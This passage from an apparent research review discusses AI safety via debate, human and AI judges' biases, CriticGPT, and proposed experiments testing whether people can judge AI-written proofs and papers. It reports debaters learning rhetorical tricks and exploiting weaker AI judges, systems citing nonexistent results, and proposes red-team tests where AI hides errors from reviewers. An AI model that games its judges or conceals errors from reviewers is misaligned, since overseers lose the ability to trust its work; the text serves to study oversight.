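Debaters can also win by exploiting judges' weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as extra length, needless jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

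The researchers kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so tricks chosen at random would probably work less well. But a system trained to win debates would also keep the tricks that worked. If both sides learned the same tricks, though, the effects might partly cancel out.

Experiments on training with debate give mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues found that training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues credit Kenton and colleagues with the first evidence that training with debate reduces such exploitation, compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. In Kenton and colleagues' study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge is told to reject any solution that relies on an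 advanced result without proving it, because a system might cite a result that doesn't exist. Editors could adopt the same rule for AI-written proofs.

Written criticism is a simpler aid, because only one system has to argue. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies judges who see a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's case. In 2024 OpenAI researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer code, and tested it partly on bugs that people had inserted on purpose. It caught more of these than human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with it made fewer false reports than it did alone. A person can often settle a dispute about a bug by running the code, but in philosophy a judge has to decide whether a clever objection is correct, which may be as hard as judging the original argument.

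All these aids may also weaken as the gap between judge and author grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who tested oversight in four kinds of game, including debate. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but the rates in all four games fell as the system under review became stronger.

### Tests that could settle the question

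The most direct test would use problems that the judges had tried and failed to solve. Researchers could give mathematicians a set of problems, record which ones each person solved, and then ask everyone to judge several proposed solutions, some of them wrong. If people judged solutions almost as well on the problems they had failed to solve as on those they had solved, that would be good evidence that recognising a correct solution is easier than producing one. If their accuracy fell toward chance on the hardest problems, this would hold only for problems near their own level.

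Mistakes that researchers plant by hand in the wrong solutions will probably resemble human mistakes, which reviewers already know how to find. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team uses AI help to find them. A harder test would be to train the system against the same reviewers until they missed its errors, then check whether any aid helped. The collection should also include sound papers, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

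OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts could be used to test people's judgement on questions whose answers nobody has checked yet. Mathematicians could pick 50 at random and record how likely they think each main theorem is to be true, before and after reading an AI system's criticism. People would then try to prove or refute all 50 theorems in Lean. The choice should be random because people left to choose would probably formalise the papers they already believed. The mathematicians should also judge each paper's own argument separately, since a Lean proof may use a different one.

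Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar use of finished research that an AI system hasn't seen. Non-experts in different kinds of team would try to reach the known results with the system's help, and researchers would compare how often each kind succeeded. This would test judgements of importance as well as truth if the teams also had to predict which of several projects would turn out to be useful.

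Only part of this is possible in moral philosophy. Researchers could plant a step that doesn't follow, or a word that changes meaning halfway through an argument, and count how many readers noticed. But a reader who found every planted fault could still accept a false conclusion, and nobody could score that mistake.
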